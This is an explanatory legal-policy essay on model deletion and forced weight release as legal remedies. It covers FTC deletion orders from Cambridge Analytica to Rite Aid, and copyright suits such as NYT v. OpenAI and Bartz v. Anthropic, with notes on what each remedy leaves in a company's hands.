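# Model Deletion and Forced Release as Legal Remedies, and Their Effects on AI Safety

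## What deletion and release orders act on

Model deletion is a legal remedy in which a court or regulator orders a company to destroy an AI model it has trained, as well as the training data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, first ordered it in 2019, and private litigants have since begun to ask courts for it. Some critics propose forced release as an alternative for models built unlawfully. The company would have to publish the model, and anyone could then download and run it.

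Either order ends a company's exclusive hold on something it may have spent a lot of money to make. For safety, the orders differ most in what can happen afterwards. A company that has deleted a model can train a similar one if it still has the engineers, the computers and a lawful supply of data. The new model may not match the old one exactly. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Model Disgorgement* that even retraining on the same data can change a model's behaviour enough to break software that depends on it. But a near match is as bad as the original if the concern is a dangerous ability.

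The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence, says that a developer cannot recall a model after release, because anyone can download it, alter it, share it and run it on their own computers. A court that later regretted a release order would have no way to collect the copies.

### Weights, checkpoints and derivative models

To make a model, developers run training data (text, photographs, recordings) through a network of simulated neurons. The network guesses, for example, which digit a handwritten mark shows. A program measures the error and slightly adjusts the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the neurons. These numbers are the model weights, also called parameters. After a very large number of adjustments, the guesses become accurate. A company can run the finished model after the training data is gone, because the model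 does not look anything up in that data.

Training is the expensive part of producing a model. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend 2025) cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and describes the weights as the primary asset that the money buys. Anyone who obtains the weights can largely reproduce what the model does without training anything.

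A company rarely has just one set of weights. During training, developers save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. A checkpoint from late in the run can be almost as capable as the finished model, so if a deletion order covered only the final file, the company could comply and keep that checkpoint.

Orders may also cover derivative models, which developers make from an existing model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to specialise it or change its behaviour. They can also merge its weights with those of another model, or use distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. Distillation is hard to cover in an order because the second model has some of the first one's ability but none of its weights, and its developers may never have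 touched the original data. According to *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a paper on models trained on other models' output, US copyright law allows a court in exceptional cases to order the destruction of an infringing model together with its "derivative artifacts". Derivatives can also be hard to find. Even changing the file format produces a file that no longer matches the original, as when the software company Red Hat re-encoded the weights of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and published the result as *Kimi K3 FP8 BLOCK*.

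### Hosted access and downloadable weights

Most people who use a leading model have hosted access, which means the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and users send it requests. The company can filter the requests or cut off a user. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic used this control in June 2026, when it offered a single model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which classifiers (programs that sort requests) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. The classifiers worked because users had to go through them, whereas a person with the weights could have run the model without them.

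An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from "open source", which traditionally means that the code, data and methods are public too. Many developers who call their models open publish the weights but withhold the training data. This hardly limits reuse, because a user with only the weights can fine-tune the model at little cost, including to remove its safeguards. A forced release of the weights would therefore pass on nearly everything the model can do, even if the company never disclosed the training data.

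Licence terms restore little of the developer's control. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbade. Developers may not even learn of such uses, since copies can circulate and run out of their sight, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also notes.

### The size of the object

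For something so costly, a model takes up very little room. The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes that each one occupies. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a version of its model Kimi K2 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* lists a trillion parameters in an 8-bit format, and eight bits make one byte:

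1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about 1 terabyte.

Developers can also use fewer bits to store each weight. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight.

Files of this size fit on a single consumer drive. Western Digital (2024) introduced a portable hard drive that holds 6 terabytes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Samsung crams 8TB into a tiny portable SSD that weighs 96 grams*, reported on a faster 8-terabyte drive priced at $2,880. It has room for four copies of Kimi K3, and reading one copy would take under seven minutes at the drive's rated speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models, but a model with ten times as many weights as Kimi K2, at one byte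 each, would fit on two of these drives.

Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. The hardware Dell lists as compatible with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which is well beyond what a household owns. But people can rent instead of buying, so the hardware requirement slows the spread of a published model less than it might seem to. When Willison wrote about the release, seven providers were selling access to Kimi K3 through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

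An inspector who wants to confirm a deletion has to look for a copy of the model that an employee could carry out of the building in a pocket, and a company could comply with a release order with one upload.

### The legal words

A remedy is what a court or agency orders to deal with a breach of the law. The most familiar remedy is damages, money that the wrongdoer pays the victim to make up for a loss. Disgorgement requires the wrongdoer to give up what it gained from the wrong, even if nobody can measure the victim's loss. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a court can punish a party that disobeys it. A consent order is a binding order that a company accepts in a settlement, usually without admitting wrongdoing.

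Officials and scholars often call model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement". Wilf-Townsend thinks, with good reason, that the name is wrong. Disgorgement must be proportional to the unjust gain and requires proof that the gain came from the wrongdoing. The FTC's deletion orders have required neither. They cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, so a company could lose a very large model over a small part of its training data. A deletion order also takes the model from the company without giving it to anyone else.

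Calling deletion "disgorgement" has legal consequences. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Margot Kaminski explains that in 2021 the US Supreme Court stopped the FTC from using one of its main statutory powers to recover past profits. If deletion counted as disgorgement in that sense, the ruling might threaten it. Wilf-Townsend argues that a deletion order is instead a kind of injunction, because it governs a company's future conduct and takes no money from it.

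### What remains when only the data goes

Before 2019, regulators who caught a company misusing data would typically fine it, make it promise to change its practices and perhaps have it destroy the data. The company could comply and keep using a model it had trained on that data. This is why the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo app company that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures, also covered the resulting models.

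Professor Tiffany Li coined the term "algorithmic shadow" for the imprint that training data leaves in a model, which remains after the data is deleted. Most of this imprint is general skill. A face recognition model trained on a million photographs gets better at recognising strangers who appear in none of them, and it keeps that improvement after the photographs are deleted. The company therefore keeps the commercial benefit of having wrongfully used them. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that if the penalty costs less than a licence would have, taking the data without permission is the rational choice.

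The rest of the shadow is memorised material. Models sometimes store passages or images from their training data almost intact, and users can make them reproduce this material, by accident or on purpose. Developers call this regurgitation and try to prevent it. This part is more alarming for people whose private records were in the training data, because the company may have wiped its database and still hold a copy in the weights.

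Nobody can simply remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Each training example slightly changes many weights, and each weight reflects many examples. Achille and colleagues conclude that it is very difficult to work out how any particular piece of data affected a large trained model. Deleting the whole model avoids that problem, which is a large part of its appeal to regulators.

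### Deletion and the milder orders near it

Regulators order deletion for two reasons, which the legal scholar Christina Lee distinguished early on. In data-based deletion, the model must be deleted because the company unlawfully obtained, kept or used the training data. In use-based deletion, the model may have to be deleted because its use causes harm, even if the company handled the training data lawfully.

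Several milder orders, including suspension, can look like deletion from the outside because the public loses access to the model. On June 12, 2026, three days after the public release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both versions of the model. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. As Perez recounts, Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1. Anthropic could restore the service that quickly because it had kept the weights.

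Withdrawal from sale is meant to last longer, but it too leaves the weights with the company. Kaminski notes, following Lee, that the EU's AI Act lets authorities order an AI system withdrawn or recalled, much as they might a faulty appliance. Such an order protects the people who would have used the product. It does less about the dangers of the weights themselves, because the company can still use the model internally and someone can still steal it.

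A retraining order is the one most easily confused with a deletion order. It requires the company to train a replacement model from scratch without the offending data. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with less computation, by altering the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen that data. After either one, the company still has the original weights, on a server or in a backup, unless the order also requires it to destroy them.

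## The Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders, 2019 to 2026

Most practical experience with model deletion comes from the FTC. Between November 2019 and January 2025, it ordered at least ten companies to delete models or algorithms along with the data used to build them. Each order defines in a sentence or two what the company must delete, and these definitions differ more than the shared label "algorithmic disgorgement" suggests.

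### Cambridge Analytica, Facebook and YouTube

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC alleged that it had misled users of an app called GSRApp by claiming that the app would not collect information that identified them. The company then trained algorithms on the data to target political and commercial advertising. In its final order, dated November 25, 2019, the FTC gave the company ten days to destroy the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated from it "in whole or in part".

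The company was bankrupt and never answered the complaint. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*, the FTC's rules therefore allowed the commissioners to take the alleged facts as true and enter a final decision. The company did not consent to the order, although Wilf-Townsend lists it as a consent order. A written Commission opinion normally carries more weight as precedent than a settlement, but this one carries less than usual because nobody argued the other side. Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, and Alexander Nix, the consultancy's former chief executive, did settle, and the FTC required both to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

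That year, the FTC let the companies with the most valuable models keep them. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order, partly through its use of face recognition, but kept the technology. In September the FTC fined Google and YouTube for collecting children's data without their parents' consent, but let them keep their algorithms. The commissioners approved both settlements by three votes to two. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented both times, objecting that a fine would not reverse the "increased value" that YouTube's predictive algorithm had gained from "ill-gotten data".

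### Everalbum

Everalbum ran Ever, a free app for storing photos. In February 2017 it added a feature that sorted users' pictures by the faces in them, and it switched face recognition on by default. In a July 2018 help article, it told users that the feature was off unless they enabled it, which was untrue for most of them until April 2019. It also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. It used faces from users' photos in four efforts to develop face recognition technology, and used the results of one of them in services it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. This is the FTC's account in the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021). Everalbum neither admitted nor denied it.

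The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum sets out the terms of the order, which became final on May 6, 2021. The order introduced the term "Affected Work Product", which later orders copied, and defined it as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that Everalbum had collected from Ever's users. Biometric information includes ordinary pictures of an identifiable person's face. Everalbum had 90 days to delete or destroy all such work product. It then had to certify the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. FTC staff could demand records and interview employees who agreed to talk, but the order did not provide for an outside inspector.

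Everalbum could keep its face embeddings, the strings of numbers that describe a face, for any user who gave express consent within the 90 days. But it had to delete a model trained on the same user's photos, because the definition of work product makes no exception for consent. The company could also keep material it was legally required to preserve, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit. It had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and destroy the material within 30 days of the requirement ending.

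Everalbum paid nothing. Chopra supported the order but called the lack of a penalty unfortunate. He explained that the FTC could not seek penalties for a first offence of this kind because the commissioners had never turned their many settlements over deceptive data practices into a formal rule. Breaching the order, including its deletion clause, can however bring civil penalties.

Chopra supported the order mainly because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this "an important course correction" after the Google and Facebook settlements. He also considered face recognition fundamentally flawed and biased. He supported moratoria on it and wanted the FTC in the meantime to take such systems away from companies that had built them unlawfully. The order fits his argument about forfeiture much better than his objection to the technology, because Everalbum could still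 build a new face recognition model if it told users what it was doing with their faces and got their express consent.

Rebecca Slaughter, another commissioner, concentrated on deterrence. In a 2021 article with two co-authors, she argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from "any algorithm developed using it". She hoped that others thinking of collecting data illicitly to train AI would conclude, "Not worth it." Under her approach, the FTC does not have to work out how much a company gained, which is often the hardest part of setting a fine. But her argument depends on the model's value coming mostly from the unlawful data. That was plausible for Everalbum, which had trained a specialised tool largely on its own users' faces.

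### WW and Kurbo

The next order went to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management app for children as young as eight. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The FTC alleged that Kurbo's sign-up page let children sign up without a parent by claiming to be at least 13, and that the companies kept children's data longer than they needed it. It was the first deletion order in a COPPA case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

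The law firm Wiley Rein quotes the order's main terms in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The order defines "Affected Work Product" as the Everalbum order did, except that the data is personal information collected from children through the Kurbo programme. As in that case, the deadline was 90 days, and the companies had to swear to the deletion themselves. This time they also paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, which the FTC could seek because COPPA is backed by a formal rule. A federal court approved the order on March 3, 2022.

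Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC did not accuse Kurbo of training any algorithm on the children's data and identified no affected work product. The model-deletion clause may therefore have had no practical effect on the companies. If so, the Kurbo order is better evidence that the FTC had begun to treat model deletion as a standard term than that the remedy works.

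### How the wording changed

The FTC continued to use the remedy for three more years. The table gives the operative wording of the later orders, mostly as Wilf-Townsend quotes it.

| Company and date of order | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete besides the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, June 2023 | Treatment of customers' home video recordings | Models or algorithms developed from "review and annotation" of the recordings, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" |
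| Edmodo, June 2023 | Collection of schoolchildren's data without valid consent | Models or algorithms developed using data that lacked a parent's consent or a school's authorisation |
| Rite Aid, February 2024 | Face recognition that misidentified customers as criminals | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from customers' photos and videos |
| X-Mode, April 2024 | Sale of people's location data | "any model, algorithm or derived data" developed using specified data |
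| Avast, June 2024 | Sale of browsing data by a firm that had promised to block tracking | "any models, algorithms, or software" developed from specified data |
| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, January 2025 | Sale of people's location data | Similar to X-Mode |

A company can always delete a file it can find, but it could argue that the Ring order's feasibility exception also covers a model from which it cannot remove the influence of particular recordings. Nobody can easily remove that influence from a large trained model, so the exception would then excuse nearly all such models. The order's definition might also exclude a model trained on recordings that no employee had reviewed or labelled.

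The Edmodo order is narrower than Everalbum's on consent. Under the text in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), the company could keep a model trained only on data that a parent or school had properly approved. It could also keep models trained on data from services it provided to foreign governments, which the order does not cover. The deadline and the sworn statement match Everalbum's. The order set a $6 million penalty but suspended it based on Edmodo's sworn financial statements, while the duty to delete stayed in force. A regulator can therefore use deletion against a company that cannot pay a fine.

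The Rite Aid order comes closest to requiring deletion because of how a model was used. The FTC's complaint concerned what the pharmacy chain's system did to shoppers, and the system would have done the same harm if Rite Aid had obtained every photo lawfully. But the order identifies the models by their data. Its wording would not cover a face recognition model that a supplier had trained entirely on other pictures, even if that model produced the false matches. An agency that wanted to remove a model because of its behaviour would need to name the model itself.

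These definitions probably cover most checkpoints and derivative models, although none mentions them. Distilled models are the doubtful case, since their developers may never have used the original data. The oldest wording is the most likely to cover them, because a distilled model could well count as work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data. It is harder to describe one as a model developed "using" the data.

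The models in these cases were also small by current standards. The FTC's complaints give few technical details, but Wilf-Townsend thinks it is reasonable to assume that the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum models were fairly specialised tools that relied heavily on the unlawful data. The FTC has not used the remedy on a large general-purpose model, and none of these cases arose because a model had dangerous abilities.

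### The Amazon Alexa order

In the case over its Alexa voice assistant, Amazon agreed to delete data but not models. Commentators often list it as a deletion case. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026), for example, names Amazon, Weight Watchers and General Motors as companies that accepted the deletion of data or algorithms.

In May 2023 the FTC charged Amazon with violating COPPA and deceiving parents about deleting recordings of their children's voices. Amazon had recorded and transcribed the voices to train its speech models. The facts resemble Everalbum's, but the order of July 2023 did not require Amazon to destroy any existing model. Under the order, once Amazon had deleted recordings as the law required, it could not "subsequently use such information for the creation or improvement" of its models or tools. Amazon therefore kept whatever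 its speech models had already learned from the children's voices. Part of the confusion about this order may come from Ring, an Amazon subsidiary that did accept a model deletion clause that summer.

The FTC was selective in other cases too, even when it was using this remedy most. In January 2025, the same month as the Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla orders, it settled with the video game company Cognosphere over allegations that included unlawful data collection, and apparently did not seek model deletion.

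### The agency's legal authority

No statute gives the FTC a specific power to order model deletion. Section 5 of the FTC Act broadly prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices but specifies little about the consequences for companies that engage in them. The commissioners can enforce it by issuing a cease-and-desist order themselves, as they did with Everalbum, Avast and the sellers of location data, or the government can go to a federal court, as it did with Kurbo, Ring, Edmodo and Rite Aid. Section 13(b) of the Act authorises the FTC to ask a court for a permanent injunction. The judge weighs the interests of the parties and the public, but the FTC does not have to show, as a private plaintiff normally must, that money could not repair the injury.

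Slaughter based the remedy on the Commission's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". That standard is hard for the "in whole or in part" clause to meet, and critics consider the clause badly disproportionate.

In April 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's power under Section 13(b) in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC had relied on that section for about forty years to recover money for defrauded consumers, and the justices held unanimously that it does not authorise this. They left intact the power to obtain injunctions that do not require payment, which is why Wilf-Townsend's classification of deletion as an injunction matters. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the FTC called the decision correct and asked Congress for new legislation to recover money for consumers, though it could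 continue to seek deletion without such legislation.

Wilf-Townsend's argument is sound as a reading of the ruling, but the FTC's own officials have made it harder to defend. Early in 2021, shortly before the decision, acting chair Slaughter explained the Everalbum order by comparing it to the recovery of money: "We routinely obtain disgorgement of ill-gotten monetary gains" (quoted in Weil, *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, 2021). A company fighting a deletion order could cite that comparison, and Chopra's talk of forfeiture, as evidence that the order punishes past conduct. The FTC would do better to show that continued use of the model would keep causing harm. That is easy to show for a system that still misidentifies shoppers, but much harder when the unlawful data made little difference to the model.

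No court has had to choose between these positions, because the companies have settled. Everalbum waived its right to judicial review, and Edmodo waived its right to appeal. Judges signed the Kurbo and Edmodo orders, but approving a settlement does not require deciding whether the FTC could have won the same terms against a company that objected. Wilf-Townsend found no ruling on the remedy as of 2025. The FTC's lawsuit against Kochava, a data broker it accused of selling data on people's movements to and from places such as clinics and shelters, might have produced a decision on how far an injunction can go, but in February 2026 the FTC told the court that it had reached a proposed settlement. The FTC's power to order deletion appears to have remained untested in the spring of 2026, and a company with a model worth billions of dollars would have a far stronger reason than Everalbum to challenge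 it.

### The change of course

In 2022 the FTC gave notice that it was considering writing the remedy into a regulation. It had not done so by 2025, and its leadership has since changed its approach. Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference on March 30, 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". According to Hughes and Whitford, he added that "all options are definitely on the table" but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". He also did not want the agency to use settlements to regulate privacy in advance, which he distinguished from law enforcement.

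The recent settlements are consistent with his remarks. On the day he spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid over the sharing of millions of users' photos. It required neither payment nor deletion. Disney agreed to pay $10 million over alleged COPPA violations but did not have to delete anything. The agency still orders companies to delete data. In September 2025 it required the robot toy maker Apitor to delete children's information it had collected unlawfully unless it notified the parents and got their consent. In December it proposed an order requiring the school software company Illuminate Education to delete data it did not need (Melton, *FTC Order Underscores Growing Focus on Children's Privacy*).

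These cases do not prove that the FTC has abandoned model deletion. Apitor and Illuminate may have had no models worth deleting, but nobody alleged that Kurbo had any either, and the FTC still included the deletion clause in that case. The OkCupid case is stronger evidence that the FTC has abandoned the remedy, because an outside company had received a large collection of face images and location data. Under Chopra's reasoning, the FTC would at least have asked what anyone had built with that data.

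In December 2025 the Commission also set aside one of its own orders, issued in 2024 against Rytr, an AI writing service that it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. The commissioners decided that the complaint had no basis in law, and the FTC told the Senate that the decision was part of an effort to reassure the AI industry. Rytr was not a deletion case, but the deletion orders also contain duties that last for years, and Everalbum's order runs for at least twenty. A future Commission could release a company from those duties, though by then the company should have destroyed the model.

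## Deletion claims under copyright and privacy law

The FTC obtained its deletion orders by consent or, against Cambridge Analytica, by default. A copyright owner who wants a model destroyed must win a lawsuit and then persuade the judge that money is not enough. The leading American cases have so far led to a very large settlement and several rulings on infringement, but no order to destroy a model. In Europe, data protection regulators can order erasure without going to court, but they have been slow to use that power on models.

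### What the Copyright Act lets a court destroy

Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503(b)) lets a court, in its final judgment, order the destruction of copies that the infringer made or used unlawfully. The order can also cover plates, moulds, film negatives and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced" (phonorecords are recordings of sound).

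Unlawfully copied training data clearly falls within the section, because the files are copies. A copyright owner has two arguments that the model does too. The first is that the weights are themselves a copy. The Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. If users can get a model to produce a newspaper article almost word for word, the article must in some sense be fixed in the weights. But this argument works only for memorised material, and the law professor Pamela Samuelson notes in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (2024) that models do not generally contain recognisable expression from the works in their training data.

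The other argument is that the model is an article "by means of which" copies can be reproduced. Read literally, the phrase covers any model that regurgitates its training data. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and a printing plate or film negative exists to reproduce one particular work, while a language model mostly produces text that isn't copied from anyone. The word "such" is a bigger problem for the copyright owner, because it ties the article to the infringing copies. A model that learned from a work without memorising it cannot reproduce that work, even if the training was unlawful.

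A copyright owner needs to show what is in the model, whereas the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording covers a model because of where it came from. Owners would not need to show this if courts accepted that an infringing step taints whatever the infringer builds with it. Samuelson calls this the "fruit of the poisonous tree" theory and reports that courts have so far been unwilling to adopt it in copyright.

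Even if a model falls within section 503(b), a judge need not order its destruction, because the section provides only that a court "may" do so. A copyright owner can instead ask for an injunction under section 502, which is also discretionary. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money cannot adequately compensate it, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest. Courts apply the same test in copyright cases. In *Christopher Phelps & Associates v. Galloway* (2007), a federal appeals court used it in a dispute over a house that the owner had built from an architect's copied plans. The court refused to permanently bar him from selling or leasing the house, partly because the architect had already received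 damages. Like that house, a trained model is expensive, finished and useful, and the infringer built much of it from material that the plaintiff does not own.

### The New York Times's demand

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, seeking an order to destroy all "GPT or other LLM models and training sets" containing its work. Samuelson found that four of the sixteen complaints against AI developers at the time explicitly asked for models to be destroyed, and thought the Times's went furthest. The wording of its request is not limited to models that belong to the defendants.

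The Times must first defeat OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors, which are separate from the four in *eBay*. In September 2026, the court had still not decided the question. If the Times won on fair use, the judge would turn to the remedy.

*Irreparable injury.* The Times alleges that OpenAI's models can generate portions of its articles. If readers use that text instead of subscribing, the loss is hard to measure, which helps the Times show irreparable injury. But OpenAI could filter out such text and keep the model, so this injury supports an order restricting outputs much better than an order to destroy the model. The injury from training alone is mainly an unpaid licence fee.

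Publishers now sell licences for AI uses of their work, which makes it harder for the Times to argue that money cannot compensate it. The Times itself licensed its journalism to Amazon for AI uses in 2025. Copyright law also lets an owner who registered its works in time claim statutory damages without proving loss. Samuelson gives the range as $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 10,000 works, that would come to between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion. The Times's argument becomes harder to make as the award it can claim grows.

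*Hardship.* If a court ordered deletion, OpenAI would lose weights trained on billions of written works, most of them not the Times's. The Times would gain little more than it would from a ban on copying its articles in outputs. The Times's best reply is that courts give little weight to hardship an infringer brought on itself. That reply would be stronger if the evidence showed that OpenAI knowingly infringed.

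*The public interest.* People who had no part in the infringement use these models every day. Samuelson lists harm to the public among the reasons a court might refuse destruction, along with the developer's investment and the presence of non-infringing material in the training data. The Times can answer that the public also has an interest in journalism, which suffers if anyone may take it without paying. That argument is stronger for requiring OpenAI to pay than for destroying its models.

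The demand that OpenAI destroy its models would probably fail, most likely because money is an adequate remedy. A judge could more easily order OpenAI to destroy its copies of the articles and to stop the models from reproducing them. The claim for destruction would be much stronger against a small model trained mainly on one publisher's work and sold as a substitute for it.

### The Justice Department's intervention

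The *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in the OpenAI litigation on September 1, supports OpenAI's position that training a language model on copyrighted text is fair use. It treats training and output as separate uses, so that an infringing output would not make the training unlawful.

The filing is almost entirely about liability and never mentions destroying models, but one footnote discusses remedies. There the department contends that any forward-looking remedy must go no further than "what is necessary to afford plaintiffs complete relief". It adds that a "tiny sliver" of outputs that reconstruct the original works could not justify an order stopping outputs in general, let alone training.

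The footnote supports the first point with *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. An order that protects only the plaintiff but heavily burdens the defendant raises a different problem. The Times could also reply that its relief is incomplete while OpenAI holds weights that contain its articles. The department's remarks about national security and foreign competition may matter more, because a judge could consider them when weighing the public interest, though the filing does not bind the court.

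### Concord v. Anthropic

Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. They later asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train future models. They told Judge Eumi Lee that they were not asking the company to retrain existing models or withdraw them from the market. She still denied the injunction on March 25, 2025.

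Part of the problem was the unclear scope of the requested order. The publishers did not specify how many songs it would cover or give Anthropic a definite way to find out. Lee called the scope of the request "elusive and poorly defined" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Beats Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit*, 2025).

She also found no irreparable harm. *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, sets out her reasons. The reputational damage the publishers described came largely from Claude's outputs, and the two sides had already settled that part of the motion. The publishers had not shown that training on lyrics reduced the fees they earned from lyric websites, which do not compete with Claude. Nor had they shown why damages would not make up for any such loss.

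Farella Braun + Martel conclude that the obstacle to such injunctions is unclear law, not technical feasibility. The ruling is weak evidence that feasibility is not an obstacle, because the publishers had left retraining out of their request and Lee never had to consider whether it was feasible. Plaintiffs can also fix the problem she found with scope. The publishers' later motion concerns 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Her reasoning about harm would be much harder to overcome, because if damages can make up for the use of lyrics in training, the case for destroying a model over that training is weak.

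The publishers filed that motion on March 23, 2026, asking Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the copyright in their lyrics, both in training and in Claude's outputs. Anthropic replied in April with its own motion. The company argues that the training was fair use and that users cause any outputs containing lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee heard argument on October 21 but did not rule that day. At another hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A federal judge has dismissed the publishers' claims over a further 20,000 or more songs but allowed them to amend their complaint.

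### Bartz v. Anthropic

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The authors therefore entered settlement talks with a strong claim over the library but very little claim over the models.

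The settlement follows that division. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two sites and any copies made from them. It must destroy them within 30 days of final judgment and certify in writing that it has done so, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. These terms do not mention any model. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, adds that Anthropic certified that it had not used LibGen or PiLiMi material in any commercial model.

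Because of the word "commercial", the certificate would not cover a research model if Anthropic had trained one on the pirated books. Someone could then argue that passages memorised in that model's weights are "copies" originating from the pirated files, which the company must destroy. This reading is possible because American courts have not settled whether weights can be copies, but it is unlikely for a clause about downloaded files.

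The settlement also prevents most of these authors from asking for deletion later. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), they gave up claims for "any relief of any kind", expressly including injunctions, over Anthropic's past training on the listed books and other past uses of them. They kept their claims over model outputs and over anything the company did after August 25, 2025. The agreement does not license future training on the books.

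*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 20, 2026) approves a settlement covering 482,460 works at roughly $3,000 each. Only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 works, arrived in time. The owners of those works can still ask a court for any remedy the law allows.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, Ross bought about 25,000 memos from a contractor. The contractor had based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Samuelson lists the company among the plaintiffs that asked for a model to be destroyed.

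On September 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Ross had intended to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters had earlier told the court that the Justice Department's statement did not help Ross.

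The court did not decide on a remedy, because the appeal took place partway through the case and concerned only originality and fair use. If the trial judge does reach the destruction claim, the facts suit it better than those in the Times's case, because Ross's model had one purpose, which was to replace the plaintiff's product. But Ross has gone out of business, so an order would destroy little of commercial value. The model also retrieved existing passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, rather than generating text, so Thomson Reuters could not easily argue that it was an article for reproducing headnotes.

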